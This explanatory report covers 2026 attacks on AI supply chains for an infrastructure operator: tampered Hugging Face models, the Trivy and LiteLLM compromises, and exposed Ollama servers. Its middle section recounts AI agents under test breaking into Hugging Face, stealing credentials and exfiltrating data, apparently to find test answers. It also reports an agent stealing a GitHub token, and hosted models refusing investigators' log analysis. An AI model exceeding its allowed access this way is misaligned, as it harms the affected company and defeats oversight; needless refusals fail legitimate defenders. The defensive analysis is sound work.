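Its figures on fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Developers had built 419 new models on flagged ones, and Protect AI had flagged 43 of those too. That count may be too low, because the researchers found that most derivatives of the text-judging model had never been scanned. But malicious pickle code doesn't automatically pass to a derivative. It runs on the computer of the developer who loads the original, and when that developer saves the new weights, the software normally writes a fresh file without it. A tampered tokenizer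 or chat template is more likely to spread to derivatives.

### Downloads, detections and demonstrations

The download counts say little about how many computers the attackers reached.

| Campaign | Downloads shown | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 (HiddenLayer) | About 244,000, probably inflated | No count of infected machines |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September to October 2026 (Antipov) | More than 32,000, of which 28,412 were for one repository | Nine machines seen mining; about $5,000 in the attacker's main wallet |
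| Agent-built credential stealer, 24 November 2026 (ThreatRoundup) | Not reported | Only the agent's own machine |
| Uncensored GGUF models, November 2026 (Düzgün) | 2,428 | None reported |

The fake Qwen2 models provide the best evidence of actual harm. The nine machines, which probably belonged to one organisation, stopped mining after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Six minutes of mining would earn almost nothing, so if the $5,000 came from this campaign, other machines, which nobody has counted, must have mined for much longer. Pluto warns that downloads are not infections, and this attack worked only when trust_remote_code was on.

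Düzgün's title refers to "2400+ victims", but the figure is based on 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of dangerous downloads is probably much lower. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the total, which was recorded on 27 November, one day after the attacker changed the templates. Anyone who downloaded the models before that change got the hidden program but no command to start it, and anyone who downloaded them later still had to paste the command themselves.

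Düzgün found five malicious models among 3.27 million, but looked only for malicious chat templates and for data hidden after the weights. The scan would have missed the fake Privacy Filter, which used a script, and the fake Qwen2 models, which used Python code. It also covered only what was online on one day. The number of malicious models on Hugging Face could therefore be much higher.

Other totals err in the opposite direction. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face contained "hundreds of malicious models". It presented a technique called nullifAI as the method behind them, as several other articles did that year. Traced back to the original findings, its evidence is older and weaker than it looks:

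- The nullifAI finding dates from February 2025, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. The security company ReversingLabs had found two models, and heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that they looked like a proof of concept, which is a test that shows an attack can work.
- JFrog's "more than 100" models date from early 2024. Most of those looked like harmless experiments by researchers or curious users, according to an Ars Technica report that l33tdawg (2024) reposted. JFrog called ten of them "truly malicious".
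- The article also says that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found problems in 51,700. Nguyen and colleagues give what appears to be the same count as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories, as of April 2025. The problems include anything "unsafe or suspicious", so a harmless pickle file may well be among them.

Some reports of malware on Hugging Face don't involve AI models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (December 2026) described 3,501 applications hosted on Hugging Face that advertised fake video game cheats. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* mentions attackers who used the site to distribute a fake antivirus app for Android phones. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face for both payload delivery and stolen-data* describes a JavaScript package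 that fetched malware from one Hugging Face repository and stored stolen files in others. These attackers used Hugging Face for convenient file storage, and their victims may never have run a model. An operator might still care, because a firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would let the stolen files out.

None of the 2026 campaigns described here altered a well-known developer's own repository. An operator who checked the exact name and downloaded the model from its original developer would have avoided the look-alikes. This precaution depends on Hugging Face keeping intruders away from the genuine files. An intruder broke into the company's internal systems in July 2026, but it has seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

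## What happened when a model repository was itself broken into?

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading a dataset, and stayed for about two and a half days. It stole credentials, moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines under a single control system) and gained permission to change some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered anything that users download.

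The intruders were OpenAI models under test, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. They got in through the hub's dataset service, apparently looking for the answers to that test.

### From an uploaded dataset to the internal clusters

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open and convert it automatically so that visitors can preview and search it. The programs that do this are called workers. A worker reads the dataset's configuration to find out where the data is and how to load it, and the intruder exploited that step in two ways. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, explains them in a summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*:

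1. The intruder used HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers in which a file can keep some of its data in other files. Its dataset pointed to files on the worker's own disk. The worker read them and returned their contents as if they were ordinary data, including its own source code and settings. The settings contained passwords and access tokens.
2. The intruder then put a template in the configuration, written in Jinja2, the language of most chat templates. The worker ran the template without limiting what it could do, which let the intruder run any code it liked.

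According to the security company Elastic, the service's list of permitted web addresses blocked the intruder's earlier attempts to make the worker fetch cloud credentials over the network. But the list covered only remote addresses, not files on the worker itself, as the consultancy noze explains in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The first flaw exposed secrets without running any of the intruder's code, but Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described both flaws as ways to run code. A defender who relied on that account might check only for unexpected programs and miss a worker that was leaking its own files.

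Once it could run code, the intruder mostly relied on stolen credentials and set-up mistakes. By 19:53 UTC on 11 July it had full control of the machine the worker ran on. At 21:23 it used a stolen key to join that machine to Hugging Face's private network. At 22:43 it used the credential of a service shared by several clusters. Someone had mistakenly given that service administrator rights, so the intruder now had them too. The next day it used a key meant for build automation to connect to the private network from a machine outside the company, and reached 181 devices.

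The table follows noze's account of the five days.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry into production and spread through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials, internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up, until Hugging Face cut off access |

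These add up to 17,613 actions, the total on Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The figure is a poor measure of damage because more than a quarter of the actions came before the intruder got in, and most of the actions failed, according to Forlini. Elastic adds that the intruder sometimes repeated steps that had already worked.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, eventually flagged the break-in. Several security tools had produced warnings earlier, but noze says that nothing raised their priority or connected them during the attack. The intruder did most of its work over a weekend, which probably made this worse.

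### What the intruder read, and what Hugging Face found unchanged

Hugging Face's findings don't all rest on the same kind of evidence.

| Finding | Basis | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder opened five customer datasets | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intruder's actions | The five are only the customer content; the intruder also reached internal systems |
| It read operational records about searches on the dataset server | The same reconstruction, with network logs that show no bulk copying of the database | Small amounts of data could have left without standing out |
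| Nobody tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site) | Hugging Face found no evidence of changes | The finding is only as good as the records of who changed what |
| Container images and published packages are clean | They match the expected digests | A match can't reveal a change made to the source code before the build |
| Nobody made unauthorised changes to source code | Hugging Face reviewed the code's history and build instructions | The intruder had permission to make changes, and read some of the code |

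Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder also got into an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the intruder still opened one store that held 136 keys. The company first called the five datasets solutions to the test, but since 30 July it has said only that their names and files suggest a connection to the test.

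The finding about container images and packages has the firmest basis. A container image is a program bundled with everything it needs to run. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. As long as the intruder couldn't also alter the list of expected digests, a match means that the file is the one Hugging Face meant to publish. The intruder could have evaded this check by changing the source code first, so the separate code review matters. The intruder did open a pull request, a proposal to change code, to see how the build pipeline would react, but the review found no unauthorised change.

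Almost all of this comes from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reassuring its users. Outside specialists helped with the investigation, but noze notes that no independent forensic team had confirmed the results when the report came out. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* provides a partial check, based on more than 500 files the intruder left in public repositories. Those files can help confirm what the intruder did, but they can't rule out other activity.

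The lack of damage is also limited evidence, because the intruder did not aim to do harm. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's writers, told Forlini that the intruder ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. An intruder that wanted to do harm would have had the same access.

### Why a dataset service needs the isolation of a build system

Engineers know that a build pipeline runs other people's code, so they usually give it its own machines, few permissions and limited network access. cloudmagazin (2026) argues that data pipelines don't get these precautions because people think of them as only processing data. The security company Rapid7 similarly says that models, datasets and the scripts that load them "often behave like executable code".

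This is a particular problem for a model hub, since most of what it does is open strangers' files. Martin Alderson, a blogger quoted in Willison (2026), sees an "enormous attack surface" in the many Hugging Face services that run untrusted models and code. Hugging Face can't just refuse uploads, so it has to assume that some will take over the worker that opens them.

Proper isolation would have made each step of the July break-in harder. If the worker's settings had held no passwords, the first flaw would have exposed little more than source code. If the worker had been unable to reach the cloud provider's credential service, the second flaw would have exposed fewer credentials. Hugging Face blocked that access across the whole cluster only after the incident, according to noze. Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions would have limited the rest of the break-in.

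Blocking the worker's outgoing connections would not have been enough, because the intruder sent some of its results out through Hugging Face's own API and through datasets on the site. The worker would also have needed limits on what it could write to the hub.

Hugging Face says it has closed both loading flaws and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes "any day of the week". The company advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

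These changes apply to Hugging Face's servers, but many of its customers have the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, if Ashmere Water let contractors upload sensor recordings to a server that opened them automatically, that server would need the same isolation.

### The hosted models that refused to read the logs

Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which would have taken a long time to review by hand. It first used commercial AI APIs to access leading models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

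Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, from going to another company.

The model also helped decode the intruder's encrypted traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encryption. If the company had replaced only that quarter, the intruder could have used the rest to get back in.

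Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident happens, organizations choose and test a model they can run on their own machines. It adds that this isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Some providers might grant a known investigator an exception to those measures, but the security training company SANS considers that too unreliable to be the fallback and recommends a tested model instead.

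The advice is sound, but it rests on one company's experience, and Hugging Face has far more hardware and expertise than a water utility. Ashmere would probably do better to ask its incident response contractor which model it uses and whether anyone has tried it on real attack logs. Whoever runs the model should download it in advance, because a hub is an unreliable source during a break-in.

### Customers' secrets and the 2024 leak

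Hugging Face had reported an earlier case of unauthorised access to its Spaces platform in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), published on 31 May of that year. A Space often needs passwords or API keys to reach other services, and Hugging Face stores these for the Space's owner as "secrets". The company suspected that the intruder had read some of them.

Hugging Face revoked some of its own access tokens that were among the secrets and emailed the affected users. It also removed organisation-wide tokens, moved the secrets into a dedicated key management system, and made tokens with narrower permissions the default. Its disclosure did not include the method of entry or the number of secrets. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* described the number of affected users as unconfirmed, and TechTarget titled its report *Hugging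 Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*.

The two incidents put different people at risk. In 2024 the secrets belonged to customers, so one break-in could have given the intruder access to accounts at many other companies. In 2026 the intruder mainly took Hugging Face's own credentials and got much further into its systems. The public knows far more about the second incident, so the first may have been more serious than it appears.

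Some customers expose their secrets without a break-in. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. An attacker could use some of these credentials to change software that many people install. The credentials came from the people who made the datasets, so fixing Hugging Face's servers would not make them safe.

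### If an intruder had replaced popular models

Everything in this part is hypothetical, since Hugging Face found no altered models in July.

An intruder who could replace files on the hub would not need a fake account or a convincing name, because the malicious model would appear under the original developer's name. People who checked that name to avoid look-alikes would still download it. The intruder would not need to change many files, because a few repositories account for nearly all downloads.

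The most popular pickle file that Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month. At that rate, a malicious replacement that stayed up for two and a half days would get about 600,000 downloads. Far fewer machines would be compromised, because many downloads are repeats and PyTorch's restricted loader would block many attacks. But even one compromised machine per hundred downloads would mean 6,000 machines, and the intruder could then choose the most valuable ones.

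A patient intruder might change a chat template or a tokenizer and leave the weights alone. The change would run no code on most machines, so security software would have little to detect. Organisations that already had their own copy of the model would be safe until they next updated it. Others could find the change by checking the file against a fingerprint or signature that the developer kept outside the hub.

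Restoring the original on Hugging Face would not repair copies that had already been downloaded. Hugging Face would have to work out who had downloaded the file during those two and a half days and warn them, and many of those downloads would come from automated systems that nobody was watching.

If Ashmere ran its own language model and its server fetched the latest version at every restart, a single restart on the Sunday when that version contained the intruder's code would be enough to put the code in the office network.

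Hugging Face also publishes Transformers, the software that loads the models. A malicious release of it could run code even at organisations that used only models they had trained themselves.

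## How do compromised AI software packages lead to break-ins elsewhere?

A malicious release of Transformers is still hypothetical, but in 2026 attackers twice published malicious releases of LiteLLM, another popular AI package. LiteLLM is a free AI gateway of the kind that Ashmere Water uses to reach its language model. In March a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through a security scanner, and in October an attacker took over LiteLLM's own release pipeline. Both attacks depended on credentials that their owners already knew were at risk but had not fully cancelled.

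### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically in their build pipelines, where it can often read the pipeline's passwords and keys.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in the set-up of Trivy's pipeline. The mistake let a stranger's proposed code change start a process that had access to secrets, and the agent took a powerful GitHub token. Aqua replaced the affected credentials on 1 March, but not all at once. Anyone who still had a working token may have been able to use it to read the new credentials, and Aqua later acknowledged that this might have happened.

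According to SOCRadar, someone else carried out the original theft, and TeamPCP used the access that remained. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, it moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub pipelines so that they pointed to malicious code. (BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 of 76.) Four minutes later, it released a malicious version of Trivy itself. Whoever controls a GitHub project can move its version labels, so a pipeline that had requested the same label for months could receive different code that evening, although its owners had changed nothing.

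The stolen token stopped working at 22:42 that night. Three days later, two more malicious versions of Trivy appeared on Docker Hub, a public store of container images, so the attackers could evidently still publish there.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to check for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses that turned this check into a way in:

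- The pipeline did not ask for a fixed version of Trivy, so it could pick up the malicious one.
- All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. Some accounts say that LiteLLM's pipeline built and released the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly, probably through a maintainer's PyPI account. A direct upload seems more likely because LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source code. This also means that customers could not have detected the attack by reading LiteLLM's public code.

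The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a small file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even on machines where nobody was using LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, remote-access keys, database passwords and AI providers' API keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If that failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen secrets there. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, it also tried to start containers with full privileges on every machine in the cluster.

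But the attackers had made a programming mistake. The start-up file set off a runaway chain of new processes, which crashed a machine at the software company FutureSearch. Its engineers traced the crash to LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), when they reported the problem on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the discussion and somebody used the project owner's account to close it as "not planned". Without the mistake, the theft could have gone on much longer.

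### Why a gateway is worth attacking

The LiteLLM compromise was especially serious because the gateway stores API keys, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*. The prompts and answers that pass through the gateway may also contain confidential data.

LiteLLM is also widely used, with 15 to 20 million installations from PyPI in a normal week. Many of these are by people who never chose LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it automatically. Daniel Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them had no version restriction that would have blocked the malicious releases (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*).

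For an infrastructure operator, the theft of AI keys may do less harm than the theft of other credentials on the same machine. A thief could use Ashmere's API key to run up a bill, which the utility would eventually notice. But the malicious code took whatever it could read on the machine, and a machine running a gateway that summarises maintenance data may well also hold the password to the maintenance database.

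People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker container image escaped the March attack. The developers build that image from a list that names the exact version of each package, a practice called pinning, and neither malicious version was on the list. Docker itself gave no protection, so anyone who built their own image that day and installed the latest LiteLLM from PyPI could have received the malicious code.

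### The break-in at the European Commission

The best-documented break-in of the campaign began five days before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, published a detailed account of it.

The European Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy, which it had received as a normal software update. On 19 March the attackers used it to steal a key to the Commission's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The account supports the hosting service for public websites under europa.eu. The key also gave management rights over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission.

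The attackers used the stolen key the same day. They ran TruffleHog, a program that searches for more secrets and checks whether they work. They also used the stolen key to create a new one, attached to an existing user to avoid notice. The new key would still have worked if the Commission had cancelled only the stolen one.

On 24 March the Commission's security staff received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces, a possible account compromise and an unusual amount of network traffic. The next day the Commission informed CERT-EU and disabled both the stolen key and the new ones. By then the attackers had copied the data. On 28 March ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money from the owners of stolen data, published it online. The data was 91.7 gigabytes compressed and about 340 gigabytes uncompressed.

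The data relates to websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It includes names, usernames and email addresses. It also includes at least 51,992 files of outgoing email, mostly automated notices with little content, though some bounced messages may contain what members of the public had written.

The attackers did not alter any websites or take them offline. CERT-EU had found no sign that they used their access rights to enter the Commission's other AWS accounts, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

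CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got into the Commission through Trivy. The dates match, the attackers were after the kind of cloud credentials that the malicious Trivy collected, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time. LiteLLM played no part, although reports often cover the two attacks together. Trivy is ordinary security software, not an AI component, so the Commission would have been just as exposed if it had never used AI. An AI agent may have stolen the token that started the campaign, which would mean the attackers used AI as a tool, but the Commission's entry point was still Trivy.

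### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure deserves more trust because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. The report also says that PyPI received the first warning 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so it could not have quarantined the packages at 40 minutes.

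Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload, while PyPI's figure implies about 13:11. Either way, an administrator who searched the logs only for the widely reported 40 minutes could miss an installation at noon. LiteLLM tells users to check everything up to 16:00.

The two download counts differ mostly because they cover different periods. Hnyk found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole exposure. PyPI estimates, from the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The number of affected machines must be smaller than the number of downloads, because some machines downloaded the package more than once.

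### How many organisations, and in which sectors?

In August 2026, security companies began publishing analyses of files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK (2026) said the incident might have affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 "software pipelines". The Hacker News gave a lower figure in its headline, "2,100+". eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reported more exact figures from Hudson Rock, another security company, which help clarify the other counts.

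| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,500 (CloudSEK) | Organisations that CloudSEK connected with the stolen files |
| 2,488 (eSecurity Planet) | Business domains that Hudson Rock connected with them |
| 2,188 (SOCRadar) | Records with enough detail to attribute them to an organisation; probably the basis of the "2,100+" headline |
| 434,000 (CloudSEK) | Files, since Hudson Rock counted 433,909 of them |
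| 118,829 (eSecurity Planet) | Sets of data copied from machines that run build pipelines |

The "2,100" and "2,500" are therefore probably two counts of much the same collection, and the 434,000 figure is not a count of pipelines. CloudSEK also warned that its totals are not a count of victims, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. A file from a company's pipeline shows that the attackers collected something there, but not that anyone used a stolen password to get into anything else.

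SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95%) had files in the collection dated before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. The earliest file dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. Most of the exposure reported in headlines about LiteLLM therefore came from Trivy.

Only 103 organisations first appear in the collection on 24 March, and some of those may have been running Trivy too. LiteLLM may have had more victims than this, because the collection is incomplete and an organisation that lost secrets through Trivy could have lost more through LiteLLM a few days later. Even so, the figure of 2,500 organisations is very poor evidence of how dangerous AI packages are.

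The published analyses are weak on sectors. CloudSEK names technology, finance, telecoms, cybersecurity, manufacturing and logistics, without numbers for each. SOCRadar groups its records by country instead, with Germany first (96), followed by Brazil (72) and France (40), and it notes eight domains ending in .gov. Its selection of named organisations includes several that run essential services:

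| Organisation | Service | Secrets in the files | Pipeline runs in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortum | Energy | 823 | 455 |
| BT Group | Telecoms | 216 | 325 |
| Orange | Telecoms | 180 | 5,642 |
| Vodafone | Telecoms | 83 | 51 |
| Deutsche Bahn | Railways | 25 | 35 |

SOCRadar has high confidence that these files came from the organisations named, but that is not evidence that any of their services were harmed. The number of secrets is a poor guide to the danger, because a single working key to the right system would matter far more than the total. One organisation has 3,459 secrets in six files, perhaps because a single log repeated the same kind of data many times.

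### One theft pays for the next

PyPI describes the campaign as a cycle. Attackers put malicious code in a popular package and steal credentials from the people who install it. Some of those people publish their own packages, so the attackers can use the stolen credentials to add malicious code to those too. Datadog Security Labs lists Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm, Aqua's internal GitHub account and the security company Checkmarx as stages before TeamPCP reached LiteLLM on 24 March. Three days later, the group compromised Telnyx, a package for making phone calls from software. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it.

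The stolen files contained many credentials that the attackers could use in further attacks. SOCRadar found GitLab tokens from 309 organisations, older-style GitHub tokens from 184 and Docker tokens from 55. Depending on its permissions, each token could let a thief change software that other people install. By comparison, 157 organisations had exposed OpenAI keys and 321 had exposed AWS keys.

TeamPCP also sold stolen data that it didn't use itself. SOCRadar saw a seller on the messaging service Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign. Vect, a group that locks victims' files and demands payment, announced an alliance with TeamPCP in late March. The security company Sophos has since confirmed at least one Vect attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. An organisation that installed a bad package in March could therefore face extortion months later from people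 who had no part in compromising the package.

In May the malicious code reached mistralai, a Python package that customers' programs use to send requests to the French AI company Mistral's models through its API. On 11 May researchers at Aikido Security found that version 2.4.6 was malicious. It was part of an attack they called "Mini Shai-Hulud", which affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. SOCRadar counts Mistral among TeamPCP's targets.

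The malicious code ran when a program loaded Mistral's package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral without using the package. The malicious code was only in the package, which is separate from Mistral's API. A customer with simple needs can often do without such a package by writing and maintaining a little more code.

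### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes security scans that run in isolation, a separate repository for releases, and publishing on PyPI without a permanent credential. These changes addressed the weaknesses that TeamPCP had exploited, but in October an attacker got around them by taking over the accounts of people who controlled the pipeline.

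Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's final account, which replaces some mistaken updates from the first two days:

1. On 27 May a LiteLLM configuration file went into a public GitHub repository by mistake. It contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
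2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to get into the agent system. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token, which worked without a second login step.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect any secrets the pipelines could read. These included the tokens of two engineers.
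4. The attacker proposed a change to the release system but couldn't get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and made the system build from a malicious repository.
5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Approving a release normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could put out a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so the two extra identities mainly helped keep the attack quiet.

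The break-in at LiteLLM began with an AI component, unlike the one at the Commission. An agent that proposes code changes only needs permission to do that in a few repositories. LiteLLM's agents had control of everything, so anyone who got into the agent system gained the same control.

Version 1.107.0 was released at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October (4:40 a.m. in California). LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. At March's average of about 780 downloads a minute, PyPI alone would have delivered around 80,000 copies, many of them repeat downloads. This is a rough guess because the rate may have been different in October.

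This time the official Docker image was affected too. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that several general labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to malicious images. An operator who had switched to the Docker image because it was safe in March would have been exposed if the server fetched one of those labels while it pointed to a malicious image. Pinning an earlier version would have prevented this, and LiteLLM's private release for business customers was unaffected.

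*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the package, like version 1.82.8, ran whenever Python started. It took the AI providers' keys from the gateway's database, along with cloud credentials and browser passwords. It also installed a second program that repeated the theft every hour and could download further code, so removing LiteLLM 1.107.0 from a machine isn't enough to secure it.

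The package did not match LiteLLM's public source code, but it carried a valid signature because LiteLLM's own pipeline had built and signed it. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. On 15 November it said it had begun signing releases without a stored key, which leaves no permanent key to steal. The security company Trail of Bits has since reviewed LiteLLM's code, and LiteLLM is preparing fixes. It will send fixes for the most serious flaws to a private registry before publishing them, so operators who use only the public version will get them later.

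### Why stolen credentials stay alive

Aqua and LiteLLM both responded to the original leak. Aqua replaced its credentials within days but may have exposed the new ones to the intruder in the process. LiteLLM made a list of credentials to replace but missed one of them. These mistakes are easy to make because a large project has many credentials, and cancelling one can break whatever depends on it.

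LiteLLM's response in October shows what a thorough cleanup involves. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, treated every token and key as stolen, and began replacing them all. It couldn't safely issue a new release for about two days. That delay is embarrassing for a software company, but a utility that had to cancel every password at once might be temporarily unable to monitor its equipment, so it would have to plan the order of replacement in advance.

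Credentials that expire automatically reduce the work of responding to a theft. PyPI's Trusted Publishers gives a pipeline a new, short-lived token for each release, so a thief who copies the token has little time to use it. LiteLLM's leaked master key, by contrast, still worked after more than four months. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attacks. It doesn't protect against someone who can make the pipeline publish a release, as happened in October.

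Customers can protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release newer than, for example, three days. PyPI blocked all three malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, so a customer with this setting would have avoided them. A cooldown wouldn't have helped with Trivy's add-on for GitHub, because the attackers changed what old version labels pointed to. To avoid that kind of attack, a pipeline has to request the code by its exact identifier, which changes if the code does.

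A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the operator exempts them. It works only if somebody finds the problem during the wait. In March, the attackers' code was found because it crashed a machine, but a more careful attacker might stay hidden for longer than three days.

If Ashmere had installed one of the malicious versions, its engineer would probably think of changing the language model's API key first. The password for the historian copy's database would be easier to forget, because it has nothing to do with AI. If the nightly transfer used the same password on both sides, changing it would also interrupt the link to the control network.

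## How do exposed AI servers and stolen API keys let attackers in?

An attacker doesn't need a malicious package if an organisation has left its inference server open to the internet or published an API key by mistake. What the attacker gains depends on what the server or the key can reach:

- Free computing (LLMjacking): the attacker uses the model at the owner's expense.
- Data and secrets: the attacker reads conversations, documents, passwords or keys that the server holds.
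- A foothold: the attacker runs commands on the owner's machine, through a flaw in the server's software or a tool connected to the model.

In LLMjacking, an attacker usually finds a server, requests its list of models, sends a harmless question to check that one of them works, and then uses the model or sells access to it. The attacker is still outside the network at this point, exchanging text with the model. If Ashmere Water ran its own language model, a stranger could use it to generate text without getting any closer to controlling the pumps.

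An AI API is an entry point only when it gives an attacker secrets or a foothold. A stolen password may open another system, and a foothold lets the attacker begin lateral movement immediately.

### Why Ollama servers end up open

Ollama is a popular, free inference server as well as a download site. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that a new installation accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. It has no login, which hardly matters while other machines can't reach it.

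To let someone use the model from another computer, the owner changes one setting, and Ollama then accepts requests from every network the machine is connected to. On a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, that includes the whole internet. Anyone who finds the server can then use its models, copy them or add new ones. They can also delete models, as *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* notes.

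Users have asked for a built-in login in Ollama since October 2023. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a volunteer wrote one in 2024, but Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested that owners put a proxy in front of the server. A proxy is a separate program that can check logins before passing requests on. This works, but many owners never install one. LeakIX calls the decision negligence and compares Ollama to MongoDB, a database that once had similar defaults. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and its developers eventually changed the defaults. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ollama is closed to the network by default. But because it has no built-in login, a single mistake in that setting can expose the whole server.

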